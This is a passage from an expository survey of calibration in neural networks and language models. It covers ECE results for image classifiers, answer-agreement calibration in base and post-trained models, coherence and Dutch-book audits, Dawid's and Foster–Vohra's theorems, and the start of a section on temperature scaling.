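*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) examined 180 models from 16 families, mainly on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Several new families were both more accurate and better calibrated than the networks of 2017. They included the Vision Transformer, which applies an architecture from language models to images, and the MLP-Mixer. Neither uses the convolutions (small sliding filters) of earlier designs.

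| Network | Test images | ECE (%) | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, 5 layers | CIFAR-100 | 4.9 | Guo and colleagues |
| ResNet, 110 layers | CIFAR-100 | 16.5 | Guo and colleagues |
| ResNet, 152 layers | ImageNet | 5.5 | Guo and colleagues |
| DenseNet, 161 layers | ImageNet | 6.3 | Guo and colleagues |
| Vision Transformer, smaller | ImageNet | 1.0 | Minderer and colleagues |
| Vision Transformer, larger | ImageNet | 1.7 | Minderer and colleagues |

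The figures are not strictly comparable because the 2017 study used 15 bins of equal width, while the 2021 study used 100 bins with equal numbers of images. But finer bins usually raise the measured error, so they are unlikely to explain the lower values in the 2021 study.

The later study still found that larger models within most families had a slightly higher calibration error on ordinary ImageNet pictures. Accuracy is a separate measure, and the larger Vision Transformer in the table misclassified 11.8% of the images, compared with 19.4% for the smaller one. On blurred or otherwise corrupted pictures, the larger models tended to be better calibrated. Label smoothing, a training technique that replaces the target probability of 1 with a somewhat lower one, had seemed to fix overconfidence. Minderer and colleagues found that it only made models less confident in general. This helped on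 corrupted pictures, where models are too confident, but once the researchers had corrected each model's average confidence, those trained without label smoothing were the best calibrated.

Błasiok and colleagues attribute the difference between the generations to the amount of training data. Training lowers the loss on the training examples, but calibration on new cases requires the network to be locally optimal for the loss on those cases. The two losses differ substantially when the dataset is small enough for the network to fit perfectly, but are nearly equal when it is huge.

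The 2021 results only partly support this explanation. Minderer and colleagues trained versions of one ResNet family on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images before adapting them all to ImageNet. The larger datasets improved accuracy but had no consistent effect on calibration. For one model, the ECE was 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85% respectively. These figures were measured after temperature scaling, which corrects average confidence and would itself remove much of the damage from overfitting, so they are weak evidence against the explanation. But they don't explain the differences in calibration between families, which Minderer and colleagues suspect come from the architecture.

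### Answer agreement in base language models

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Training minimizes log loss on the next token, so the model's token probabilities should be calibrated, and they typically are. In multiple choice, this means the answer probabilities are calibrated too, because the whole answer is a single letter. In an open question, the same answer can be written as different strings of tokens, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". The loss doesn't account for their shared meaning, so calibrated token probabilities don't guarantee that the model's confidence in that answer is calibrated.

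In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked whether answer agreement is calibrated too. They grouped all possible replies by meaning and took the total probability of the most probable group as the model's confidence. The model counts as right if that group is correct, so accuracy here means the accuracy of the most common answer, which can be higher than the accuracy of a single reply.

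They prove that this kind of calibration is again equivalent to local loss optimality. The relevant change multiplies the probability of every whole reply in the top class by a factor r(c), where c is the probability of that class, and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. To lower an agreement of 0.7 to 0.6, the factor must be about 0.64.

A language model writes from left to right, however, so it can make this change only by adjusting one token at a time. Let p be the original probability of a candidate token, and let g be the probability that the reply will end up in the top class if it continues with that token. The adjusted probability is then proportional to

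p · (1 + (r(c) − 1) · g)

This is a simple formula if the network can compute c and g. To adjust even the first token, it needs an estimate of which answer its finished reply is likely to give, but it doesn't need information about which answer is correct.

From this, Nakkiran and colleagues predict that a base model's answer agreement will be calibrated whenever the model can easily learn to predict its own distribution of answers from the question alone. They prove that calibration is equivalent to local loss optimality, but the rest of the argument is partly conjecture. They prove only weaker versions of the claims that training removes every easily learned fault and that a fault is easy to learn if the model can predict its own answers.

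They tested the prediction on base models and post-trained models, which are base models trained further to follow instructions or solve problems. The models came from several families, including Qwen, Mistral and Llama, and had 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights. The questions came from two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2, and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Each prompt contained five worked examples, all answered with a word or phrase, a full sentence, or, for mathematics only, a reasoning trace (the working that a model writes before its final answer). They drew 50 replies per question at temperature 1, used up to 10,000 questions per set, and ran more than 650 evaluations. They measured calibration with SmoothECE.

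Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, whether they answered in a word or a sentence. Size made little difference. Models with a billion weights or fewer did well, and calibration error did not correlate with accuracy across the base models. Earlier work had found that larger base models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but that trend doesn't seem to hold for answer agreement. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that base models are more uniformly calibrated than image classifiers because developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises, while developers of classifiers watch the error rate and often keep training after the loss has started to rise.

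Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. A comparison of three related models with 7 billion weights helps to locate the cause. The first was the base model Mistral 7B, and the second was the same model after supervised fine-tuning, which uses log loss on example replies. The third had also gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the replies that people or other models prefer and does not use a proper loss. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. The comparison covers only one family of models, but it fits the theory, which predicts calibration only for training with log loss.

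Reasoning traces broke the calibration of answer agreement even in base models, which were calibrated on mathematics when they answered immediately but underconfident when they reasoned first. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right but often had only a weak plurality. For example, if 30 of 50 traces reach the correct answer and the others make various mistakes, agreement is 0.6. If the most common answer is right on nearly all such questions, the model is underconfident by almost 0.4. Post-trained models that reasoned first were also underconfident on GSM8K, but overconfident on the harder problems.

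According to the theory, this happens because a model that reasons its way to an answer usually can't predict that answer before it starts, so the first tokens of the trace can't reflect how often the model will reach it. The correction would still lower the loss, but it is no longer easy to learn.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested this explanation separately on GSM8K, using five sizes of the Qwen2.5 base model in all three styles. They added a small set of trainable weights to each configuration and trained them to produce the model's own final answer directly from the question. This failed for the configurations with reasoning traces and for the smallest model answering in sentences, and all of these were poorly calibrated. Fifteen configurations of one model family on one set of problems can't rule out other causes, but the test doesn't need labeled answers, so a developer could use it to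 guess where answer agreement will be unreliable before collecting any.

The prediction covers only questions that resemble the training text. For example, Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, a collection of questions about common misconceptions. It also does not cover stated confidence, which they did not test.

### Why post-training does damage

A calibrated base model still makes things up. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proves a lower limit on how often. Consider facts with no pattern behind them, such as people's birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, one should expect the base model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The general form of the result is

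error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − (valid statements / false statements) − δ

The misclassification rate is the share of statements wrongly sorted as valid or false using the model's own probabilities. The next term is small for birthdays because each person has one correct date and 364 incorrect ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at a single probability threshold, and the paper argues that pretraining keeps it small. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would model its training text poorly.

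Developers use post-training partly to reduce such errors, but it often makes calibration worse. The best-known early case is GPT-4. OpenAI's 2023 technical report showed that the base model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated and became less so after post-training. Nakkiran and colleagues cite the report and work from 2022 as evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce replies that people rate highly, often harms calibration.

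Rewarding right answers favours different answer proportions from log loss. Suppose that, given everything a model has learned, three possible answers to a question have chances of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of being right. Log loss is lowest if the model gives the answers in these proportions, so its agreement on the first answer would be 0.6. If the reward is instead 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, answering in these proportions scores 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46 points on average, while always giving the first answer scores 0.6. Training on this reward therefore pushes agreement towards 1 while the first answer's chance of being right stays at 0.6, so the answer agreement becomes more overconfident the more thoroughly the model maximises the reward.

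The same grading also discourages a model from admitting doubt. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* compares two models that know the same things. One says so when it is unsure, and the other always guesses. If each knows 60 of the 100 answers on an exam and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly, and "I don't know" is marked the same as a wrong answer, the honest model scores 60 and the guesser averages 70. Most prominent benchmarks grade this way, so a developer who selects for benchmark results will favour the guesser. The paper concludes that adding a few hallucination tests can't offset this, and that the existing benchmarks should change their scoring.

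A penalty for wrong answers can remove the advantage of guessing. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points for some threshold t that the instructions announce. A model whose chance of being right is p then expects

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

from answering, which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.5 a mistake costs 1 point, and the guesser in the example drops to 40 points while the honest model keeps its 60. At t = 0.9 a mistake costs 9 points. The rule rewards a model for knowing on which side of t its chances lie, which is less than full calibration. A model that confuses 0.6 with 0.8 loses nothing at t = 0.5.

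*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards often degrades calibration. Its remedy, discussed later, is to add a Brier score to the reward.

Post-training isn't a single procedure, though, and its effects depend on the method. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, compared three methods on the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with the same mixture of mathematics problems:

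- Supervised fine-tuning trained the model with log loss on reasoning traces from a larger model, keeping only traces with a correct final answer.
- Reinforcement learning rewarded it for correct final answers.
- On-policy distillation let it write its own traces and trained it to match the larger model's probabilities at each token.

Their confidence score is the average of −log p over the most likely next tokens. It is high when one token has nearly all the probability, because the other candidates then have very small probabilities. The score is not itself a probability, so it cannot be calibrated in the sense used here. They instead measured how well it ranks, at three stages. Before any reasoning, they used AUROC to measure how well confidence separates the problems the model will solve from those it won't. During the reasoning, they abandoned traces whose confidence fell below a threshold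 and measured the accuracy for a given number of tokens. After the reasoning, they compared a majority vote over all traces with a vote among the 10% with the highest average confidence. The table gives the results from before and after the reasoning, averaged over four sets of competition problems.

| Model | AUROC before reasoning | Vote of all traces (% right) | Vote of the most confident 10% (% right) |
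|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.59 | 46.2 | 46.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.53 | 59.8 | 54.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.32 | 57.4 | 62.8 |
| On-policy distillation | 0.64 | 58.5 | 53.5 |

After reinforcement learning, the model's confidence before reasoning had an AUROC below 0.5, which means that the model was more confident on the problems it went on to fail. Reversing the ranking would raise the average AUROC to 0.68, higher than for any other model in the table, but one needs labelled problems to know to reverse it. Once the reasoning traces were complete, the same model had the most useful confidence of the four.

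The distilled model showed the opposite pattern. Its confidence helped distinguish right from wrong solutions early in a trace, but towards the end the model became more confident in wrong solutions than in right ones. With supervised fine-tuning, the difference in confidence between right and wrong traces stayed fairly steady, which made that model's confidence the most useful for abandoning bad traces midway.

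Li and colleagues improved the vote after reinforcement learning slightly further, to 63.3%, by using only the confidence in the last 40% of each trace. They chose that interval on one of the four problem sets on which they report the gain. Two of the sets contain only 30 problems each, so their AUROC values are rough. The starting model had already been instruction-tuned, so the comparison shows how three further methods differ, but not how much calibration the base model had lost by then.

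## Can a fixed model be consistent without being calibrated?

A fixed model, whose weights stop changing when training ends, can be consistent in any of the three senses researchers give the word and still be miscalibrated. *Repeatability* means giving the same probability when a question is repeated or reworded. *Coherence* means giving logically related questions probabilities that obey the axioms of probability. *Convergence under sampling* means that an estimate settles on a fixed value as samples accumulate. These properties can make a model look trustworthy, but they depend only on how its outputs compare with one another, while calibration depends on how they compare with what turns out to be true.

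### Consistent but miscalibrated

Repeatability is the kind of consistency that is easiest to separate from calibration. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on each of 100 questions and gets 60 of them right. If nothing random enters its computation, every run on those questions produces the same answers with the same 90% confidence, so the ECE is always 0.3.

As a fixed model is sampled more, agreement among its answers converges to the probability that it gives its usual answer, which can differ from the probability that this answer is correct. Suppose that a model asked for the capital of Australia has a 0.9 chance of replying "Sydney". Agreement will typically differ from 0.9 by about 0.09 over ten samples and by about 0.003 over 10,000. It converges to 0.9 even though the capital is Canberra. If the model has the same 0.9 chance of giving its usual answer on many questions, but that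 answer is right on only half of them, the calibration error converges to 0.4.

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) distinguishes the probability that a model will write an answer from the model's degree of belief that the answer is correct. This example treats the two as the same. Sampling always converges on the probability of writing the answer, but it converges on the degree of belief only if the two are equal, which most work on answer agreement tacitly assumes. Even if they are equal, the belief may be badly calibrated.

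Coherence is more demanding, because it constrains how answers to different questions relate. If two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens must be the sum of their probabilities, and an event that is certain must have probability 1. If a coin lands heads 80% of the time, a model that treats it as fair and works out every compound question accordingly is coherent but miscalibrated.

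| Question | Model's probability | True frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Heads on one toss | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Two heads in two tosses | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Exactly one head in two tosses | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| No heads in two tosses | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| At least one head in three tosses | 0.875 | 0.992 |

The model's answers are fully consistent with each other. For example, its probabilities for two heads, one head and no heads add up to 1. Checking the answers against each other would not reveal the mistake, because they would all be correct for a coin with a different probability of heads.

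Whether the mistake appears as miscalibration depends on the questions. If users only ask whether the next toss will be heads, the model assigns 0.5 to something that happens 80% of the time. If they ask about heads and tails equally often, it assigns 0.5 every time and half of the events occur, so it is perfectly calibrated on the pooled questions. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, mention the more extreme case of a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%, and who is coherent whatever events one asks about.

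### Calibrated but incoherent

A model can also be calibrated without being consistent. Kato (2026) gives an example in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*. The probabilities a model assigns to an event A and its opposite are either (0, ½) or (1, ½), each half of the time, and A is true exactly when the first probability is 1.

Suppose half of all messages are spam. A filter uses a message's text to judge whether it is spam, and it is always right. When asked whether the same message is legitimate, the filter ignores the text and reports a probability of 0.5.

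| Message | "Spam?" | "Legitimate?" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Spam | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Both sets of answers are calibrated. Messages given a spam probability of 0 are never spam, those given 1 always are, and half of those given a 0.5 probability of being legitimate are legitimate. But the two answers for a message never add up to 1.

This is possible because calibration groups cases by one answer at a time. If it grouped them by the pair of answers instead, the filter would not be calibrated. All messages with the pair (0, ½) are legitimate, so the answer of ½ is off by 0.5. Under this stricter definition, which Kato calls joint calibration, the calibration error averaged over both questions is 0.25. None of the measures in the preceding sections requires joint calibration.

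### What incoherence can prove without labels

If a model's answers about an event and its opposite are calibrated, their averages must add up to 1, even if the answers contradict each other on every message. The average of calibrated answers to a question equals the share of cases in which the event occurs, and the shares for an event and its opposite add up to 1. In the spam example, both averages are 0.5. If the averages don't add up to 1, an auditor can prove, without seeing any outcomes, that at least one set of answers is miscalibrated.

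The size of the mismatch gives a lower bound on the calibration error. Suppose the average answer is 0.8 to "A?" and also 0.8 to "not A?", and let q be the unknown share of cases in which A is true. Since the ECE is never below the gap between average confidence and frequency, the two errors together are at least

|0.8 − q| + |0.8 − (1 − q)| ≥ 0.6

and their average is at least 0.3. The auditor cannot tell which question is at fault. If A is true in 80% of cases, the answers to "A?" may be perfect and those to "not A?" too high by 0.6, and if A is true in 20% of cases it may be the other way round. Kato proves that this ambiguity is general. Extra questions can never establish a larger error for one chosen question unless one assumes something about how well the model answers them.

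Such bounds can be interpreted in terms of betting, with the model's probability for an event as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the event occurs. If two tickets are priced at 0.8 each and exactly one of their events must occur, a bettor can sell both for 1.6 and later pay out 1, for a guaranteed profit of 0.6. A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed in the 1930s that a Dutch book exists exactly when the probabilities are incoherent.

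Kato shows that, for a model with finitely many distinct answers, the smallest calibration error compatible with those answers equals the largest weighted average profit that a bettor can guarantee with stakes between −1 and 1, where the questions' weights add up to 1. Ordinary calibration adds the restriction that the stake on a question may depend only on the answer to that question. Against the spam filter, a bettor who looked at both prices would gain 0.5 on each message by buying both tickets when they cost 0.5 together and selling both when they cost 1.5. A bettor under the restriction must place the same bet on "legitimate" every time, because its price is always 0.5, and cannot guarantee a profit. The smallest compatible calibration error is therefore zero, as it must be for calibrated answers.

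Kato's second example shows that average answers can miss calibration error. It adds two pairs of answers, (0, ¾) and (1, ¼), so that each of the four pairs occurs a quarter of the time. Both answers still average 0.5. The bettor can buy a "spam" ticket whenever it costs 0 and sell one whenever it costs 1 without ever losing money. She also buys a "legitimate" ticket at ¾, sells one at ¼ and doesn't trade at ½. She is certain to gain 0.25 on each new pair, and these pairs occur half the time, so they contribute 0.125 per message on average. With a weight of one half for each question, the calibration error is at least 0.0625.

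An auditor who measured how far each pair of answers is from adding up to 1 would get 0.1875 for the same filter. This is a valid lower bound on joint calibration error, but it is three times the largest lower bound one can prove on ordinary calibration error.

A bound of zero means only that the answers don't rule out calibration. The model that treats the biased coin as fair gets a bound of zero however biased the coin is. The exact bound is also unstable in the same way as the ECE. If the filter's two answers of 0.5 become 0.49 for legitimate messages and 0.51 for spam, the bound jumps from 0 to 0.255. Kato's remedy, which resembles the smooth calibration error, restricts the bettor to stakes that change gradually with the price. The strictest setting in his experiments lowers the bound in this example to about 0.003. The remedy makes a positive bound smaller but never zero.

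Kato tested four systems on news articles in four categories and encyclopedia entries in fourteen. For each news article, a system gave twelve probabilities, three per category: one for the category as an option in a multiple-choice question, one for the statement that the article belongs to it, and one for the statement that it does not. After a pilot with 200 items, one of the eight combinations of system and text type did not qualify for the main test. The other seven all had positive lower bounds, from 0.029 to 0.194, at a joint confidence level of 95%. These bounds became positive after 170 to 1,580 items.

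The labels for these texts were available, so Kato could also estimate the calibration errors directly. The bounds were between about half and nine tenths of the estimates, which suggests that much of the miscalibration in these systems could be detected from their incoherence. A simpler audit that only checked whether the averages were consistent with each other detected nearly as much as one with stakes that varied with the price. All the bounds assume that the auditor has the logic right. An auditor who forgets one of the possible categories can get a positive bound even for a perfectly calibrated system.

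### Dawid's theorem and the role of feedback

The coin model seems to conflict with a theorem that the statistician Philip Dawid published in 1982. As Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, summarise it, a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated. This is the certainty that Seidenfeld held against calibration as a test of forecasters, and the argument for it runs as follows:

1. A coherent forecaster has a single probability distribution over all possible sequences of outcomes.
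2. Before each event she learns how the earlier ones turned out, and she forecasts the event's conditional probability given that record.
3. According to her own distribution, the difference between outcome and forecast therefore averages zero, whatever has happened before. These differences add up like the winnings in a fair game. The average of n of them is typically no larger than 1/(2√n), which is 0.005 after 10,000 forecasts.
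4. The same is true if she selects forecasts by a rule that uses only what she knows beforehand, for example every occasion on which she says 0.7.
5. She is therefore certain that, in the long run, 70% of the events to which she gives a probability of 0.7 will happen.

If this is right, a coherent forecaster with feedback gives a probability of zero to being miscalibrated in the long run, so she contradicts herself if she admits that she might be. It then seems that such a forecaster should never turn out to be miscalibrated.

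The derivation is sound, but every probability in it is the forecaster's own, and no premise concerns how the coin actually behaves. The coin model satisfies all the premises. It can condition on the result of each toss, but it continues to report 0.5 because it treats the tosses as independent and the coin as fair. It assigns probability 1 to half of the tosses being heads, but the coin lands heads 80% of the time.

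A different coherent model might start by treating every possible bias as equally likely. After h heads in n tosses, its probability of heads is (h + 1)/(n + 2), which is 0.75 after 8 heads in 10 tosses and 0.79 after 80 in 100. This model becomes calibrated on the coin because its initial distribution did not rule out the true bias. Coherence cannot explain why only this model learns, since both models are coherent.

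The premise about feedback is just as important. Suppose a forecaster knows that a coin lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time and considers both equally likely. If she must forecast a long series of tosses without seeing any results, her coherent forecast is 0.5 each time. But she knows in advance that the share of heads will be close to 0.8 or 0.2, so her calibration error will be about 0.3. With feedback, she would soon learn which rate was correct and adjust her forecasts.

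Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that feedback can produce calibration even if the forecaster has a wrong model of the events or no model at all. A fixed formula cannot achieve this for every sequence of outcomes. For example, if it rains on exactly the days when the formula gives rain a probability below 0.5, its forecasts are too low on those days and too high on the rest. Foster and Vohra therefore let the forecaster choose each forecast partly at random, and assumed that the weather could not depend on the result of the draw. They proved that a suitable rule then makes the long-run calibration error as small as desired for any sequence of outcomes.

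A simple rule of this type allows only the forecasts 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and keeps a record for each value. A forecast of 0 cannot be too high and a forecast of 1 cannot be too low, so unless some value has been exactly right, there must be two neighbouring values where the lower has been too low and the higher too high. The rule chooses between these two at random. With the right odds, the expected effects of the next outcome on the two records cancel, except for a remainder due to the gap of 0.1, which a finer grid makes smaller. The forecasts will be calibrated, but because the rule uses no information about clouds or air pressure, they may be of little use for predicting which days will be wet.

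Neither theorem rules out miscalibration in a model with frozen weights and no outcomes in its prompt. The model answers the thousandth question as it would have if that question had come first, so if it is right on 60% of the questions where it reports 0.9, it will continue to report 0.9. Someone else has to collect the outcomes and use them to recalibrate its probabilities.

A language model's next-token probabilities multiply to a single distribution over whole texts, so Dawid's premises hold for a prompt that lists earlier questions with their outcomes, if the forecast is the token probability of the next outcome. But these premises imply only that the model is calibrated according to its own distribution. Training determines whether it actually adapts to the listed outcomes, like the model that learns the coin's bias, or keeps its forecast fixed, like the one that always predicts 0.5.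 The argument doesn't cover stated confidence, which can differ from the token probabilities.

When the distribution of questions changes, a fixed model can lose its calibration while its answers remain coherent. Kato points out that if the truth changes but the model's answers keep the same distribution, no audit without labels can detect the change. Foster and Vohra's guarantee covers changing sequences, but only in the long run, and a long record can hide a recent failure. Suppose a model reported 0.8 on 1,000 questions and was right on 800, but has been right on only 60 of the 100 since then. Its overall accuracy at 0.8 is still 78%, although its recent reports are 20 percentage points too high.

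### How incoherent language models are

Andrews and Sarkar measured Dutch-book profits for fifteen language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. They showed each model a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a given range. Four basic ranges combine into 14 events that are neither certain nor impossible, and they asked about each event in a separate session. A linear program then found the bets with the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked.

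In one case, the probabilities for two neighbouring ranges were 0.4000 and 0.3833, which sum to 0.7833, but the probability for the combined range was 0.8167. Buying a third of a ticket on each narrow range and selling a third of a ticket on the combined range earns 0.011 whatever the stock does. This profit is also the distance from coherence, since raising the two narrow probabilities and lowering the combined one by 0.011 each makes them add up.

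Average profits ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores differed far less, from 0.197 to 0.216. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between profit and Brier score. This does not show that coherence causes accuracy, because more capable models may be better at both. Some models may also have seen the actual returns in training, which would affect their Brier scores.

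GPT-OSS-120B also shows that a model can give repeatable answers without being coherent. In five passes over the same questions, 95% of its answers were identical every time, so averaging the passes barely reduced the profit. Changing the prompt had a much larger effect. Irrelevant remarks, such as that the user's phone battery was at 70%, increased incoherence, in the worst cases by an order of magnitude. When one prompt asked for the probabilities of all 14 events together, incoherence nearly disappeared. The weights were the same throughout, so a fixed model's coherence depends on how it is prompted.

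Matta and colleagues compared calibration and coherence directly. Their main tests used a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion weights and three measures of its confidence: answer agreement among 16 samples, stated confidence, and a measure called answer verification here. In answer verification, the prompt asks whether a proposed answer is true, and the confidence is the probability of the token "True" relative to "False". On 1,500 short factual questions, the researchers measured RMS calibration error, AUROC, and how far, on average, the confidences in all the different answers to a question were from adding up to 1. For two-step questions, they compared the confidence in the whole answer with the product of the confidences in the steps.

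| Reading | RMS calibration error | AUROC | Distance of total from 1 | Distance from product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer agreement | 0.251 | 0.825 | 0 | 0.257 |
| Stated confidence | 0.778 | 0.559 | 5.055 | 0.060 |
| Answer verification | 0.700 | 0.596 | 4.132 | 0.268 |

The model stated nearly full confidence in almost everything, so its confidence violated the axioms severely in one test and hardly at all in another. When its samples contained several different answers, it gave each one a confidence near 1, so the total was far too high. In the two-step test, its near-certainty in the whole answer matched the product of two near-certainties. When Matta and colleagues reworded a question, stated confidence changed by only 0.025 on average, compared with 0.163 for answer agreement. A model that is always certain passes many consistency checks simply because its confidence never changes.

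Answer agreement sums to 1 by construction, but it failed another consistency test. A question might ask for the birthplace of a film's director. If the prompt then names the director, the model only has to find the birthplace, and Matta and colleagues argue that its confidence should not fall. Agreement fell in 31% of cases, while stated confidence fell in only 4.9%.

The 31% figure probably overstates the incoherence. With 16 samples per question, chance alone produces many reversals. If the true agreement were 0.8 on both questions, the easier one would show lower agreement 41% of the time. A coherent model can also lose confidence for a good reason. If it is nearly sure that a famous director made the film, it will be confident about the director's birthplace. If it then learns that the director was someone obscure, it should become less confident.

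Matta and colleagues respond to the concern about chance by pointing out that violations got worse with more samples. But they showed this for sensitivity to rewording, not for the comparison between easier and harder questions. They also describe calibration as orthogonal to probabilistic validity, but one of their results fits that description less clearly. Asking a small Llama model to think step by step lowered its calibration error from 0.271 to 0.212 and its distance from the product rule from 0.244 to 0.144, though its sensitivity to rewording hardly changed.

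In *Beyond Calibration*, Li and colleagues audited Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that answers yes/no and multiple-choice questions with probabilities instead of text. They used 160 items, each with three labels of which exactly one applies. For every label, they asked whether it applies, whether it does not apply, and whether one of the other two applies. The sum of the probabilities for a statement and its negation differed from 1 by 0.064 on average. Repeating a request produced slightly different answers, but this noise would account for only 0.013.

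When Jev judged the three labels separately, its probabilities added up to 1.14 on average. This is also a calibration error, and we can prove it without knowing which label is correct. Exactly one of the three labels applies, so statements that a label applies are true one third of the time, but Jev gave them an average probability of 0.38. An ordinary calibration test on multiple-choice questions would have missed the excess, because Jev's probabilities on those questions always add up to 1.

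Li and colleagues measured the confidence of Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model, in two ways on the same questions about negation. With token probabilities, the sum for a statement and its negation differed from 1 by 0.293 on average, and in 196 of 480 pairs the model gave "no" the higher probability for both. With stated confidence, the average difference was 0.122, and the model more often leaned towards "yes" for both. The same weights produced opposite errors, so the incoherence comes at least partly from how confidence is measured.

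Training on log loss can itself make a model's answers depend on wording. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) proves this for a simple case. Suppose half of the writers in the training text assert a claim and half deny it, and those who assert it wrote 80% of the formal texts and 20% of the informal ones. A perfect predictor of this text gives the claim a probability of 0.8 after a formal prompt and 0.2 after an informal one. A bettor can then buy a bet on the claim at 0.2 and sell it at 0.8 for a guaranteed profit. Both probabilities are correct as predictions of the text, because a writer's style is evidence of what they will write, but a user's style is not evidence of whether the claim is true. More data or a larger network would not remove the difference between the two probabilities.

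### Whether enforcing coherence helps

Replacing incoherent answers with the nearest coherent set, measured by the sum of squared changes, always improves their Brier score. If a model gives a probability of 0.9 to A and 0.5 to its opposite, the nearest coherent answers are 0.7 and 0.3. The table shows the total Brier penalty for the two answers.

| Outcome | Before, with 0.9 and 0.5 | After, with 0.7 and 0.3 |
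|---|---|---|
| A is true | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| A is false | 1.06 | 0.98 |

The penalty falls by 0.08 in either case, so the correction needs no labels. It does need the correct logical relation between the questions, and it doesn't change the coin model's answers, because they are already coherent.

The same correction can make calibration worse, as Kato notes. For the calibrated spam filter, it changes (0, ½) to (¼, ¾) and (1, ½) to (¾, ¼), the nearest coherent answers. Messages given a spam probability of 0.25 are never spam and those given 0.75 always are, so the calibration error rises from 0 to 0.25. The average Brier score still improves, from 0.125 to 0.0625, because the answers to "Legitimate?" now distinguish between the messages. In Murphy's decomposition, resolution improves by more than reliability worsens.

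In practice, incoherence has been a useful warning sign of inaccuracy. Kato reports that in 2025 Daniel Paleka and colleagues measured arbitrage profits on groups of related forecasts by language models, and found that they correlated with Brier scores that became known only later. This correlation can help someone choose between forecasters before the events happen, but it doesn't show that making a particular forecaster more coherent will make it more accurate.

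Dragonevskiy tested this with a correction applied after the model had answered. Accuracy rose from 53% to 61% on pairs of a statement and its negation, but fell from 50% to 47% on pairs of the same statement in two formats. The guarantee concerns the Brier score, which can improve without more answers falling on the right side of 0.5.

He also trained models to be coherent by adding a penalty equal to the profit a bettor could guarantee from the model's answers to a statement and its negation, or to the same statement in two formats. In the initial experiment, four runs with a Qwen model of 1.5 billion weights combined this penalty with ordinary training on true and false statements. Incoherence on negations almost vanished, but two runs collapsed. Some of the collapsed answers were 0.5 for every statement, and others were extreme and consistent with each other but unrelated to the truth.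 Average accuracy on new facts was 79%, compared with 86% without the penalty.

Another experiment added a Brier score on statements whose truth was known, to tie the probabilities to facts. The table shows averages over ten runs of each version.

| Training | Incoherence on negations | Profit between formats | Accuracy on new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 | 83.2% |
| Facts and Brier score | 0.118 | 0.137 | not given |
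| Facts, Brier score and betting penalty | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 84.8% |

Eight of the ten runs with both additions met the stability standard Dragonevskiy had set beforehand. The betting penalty accounts for the improvement between formats, since the Brier score alone did not help there. Both contributed to the improvement on negations. The work has a single author, has not been peer reviewed, and reports accuracy instead of calibration error. It therefore shows that a model can become more coherent without losing accuracy, but not whether its probabilities become better calibrated.

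In *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, Matta, Naphade and Zou present a similar method, Reinforcement Learning from Exploitation, which penalises four types of Dutch book after ordinary training. It improved coherence more than fine-tuning on the Brier score did, including on questions unlike those in training. The method directly rewards coherence, though, and the coin model shows that a more coherent model need not be better calibrated.

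Some models have little incoherence for such a penalty to reduce. Before this training, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights had a median incoherence of only 0.0001 on Dragonevskiy's main measure, but it gave most statements a probability close to 0 or 1. He concludes that part of its apparent coherence was overconfidence.

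## How calibration is improved

Improving calibration requires labelled outcomes, because a model's answers can be consistent with one another and still be wrong. The methods that need the least computation adjust the model's output probabilities without changing its weights. Others estimate better-calibrated probabilities from the network's internal activations, or train the network to report them.

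### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a single number T before the softmax step, just as the sampling temperature does. With T = 2, the logits 4, 2 and 0 from the earlier example give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 instead of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The first answer is now 2.7 times as probable as the second, down from 7.4 times. Dividing by a positive number keeps the logits in the same order, so the top answer stays the same and the network's accuracy cannot change.

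A user picks the sampling temperature to suit the text, whereas here labelled cases determine T:

1. Set aside labelled cases that the network did not train on.
2. Run the fixed network on them once and store the logits.
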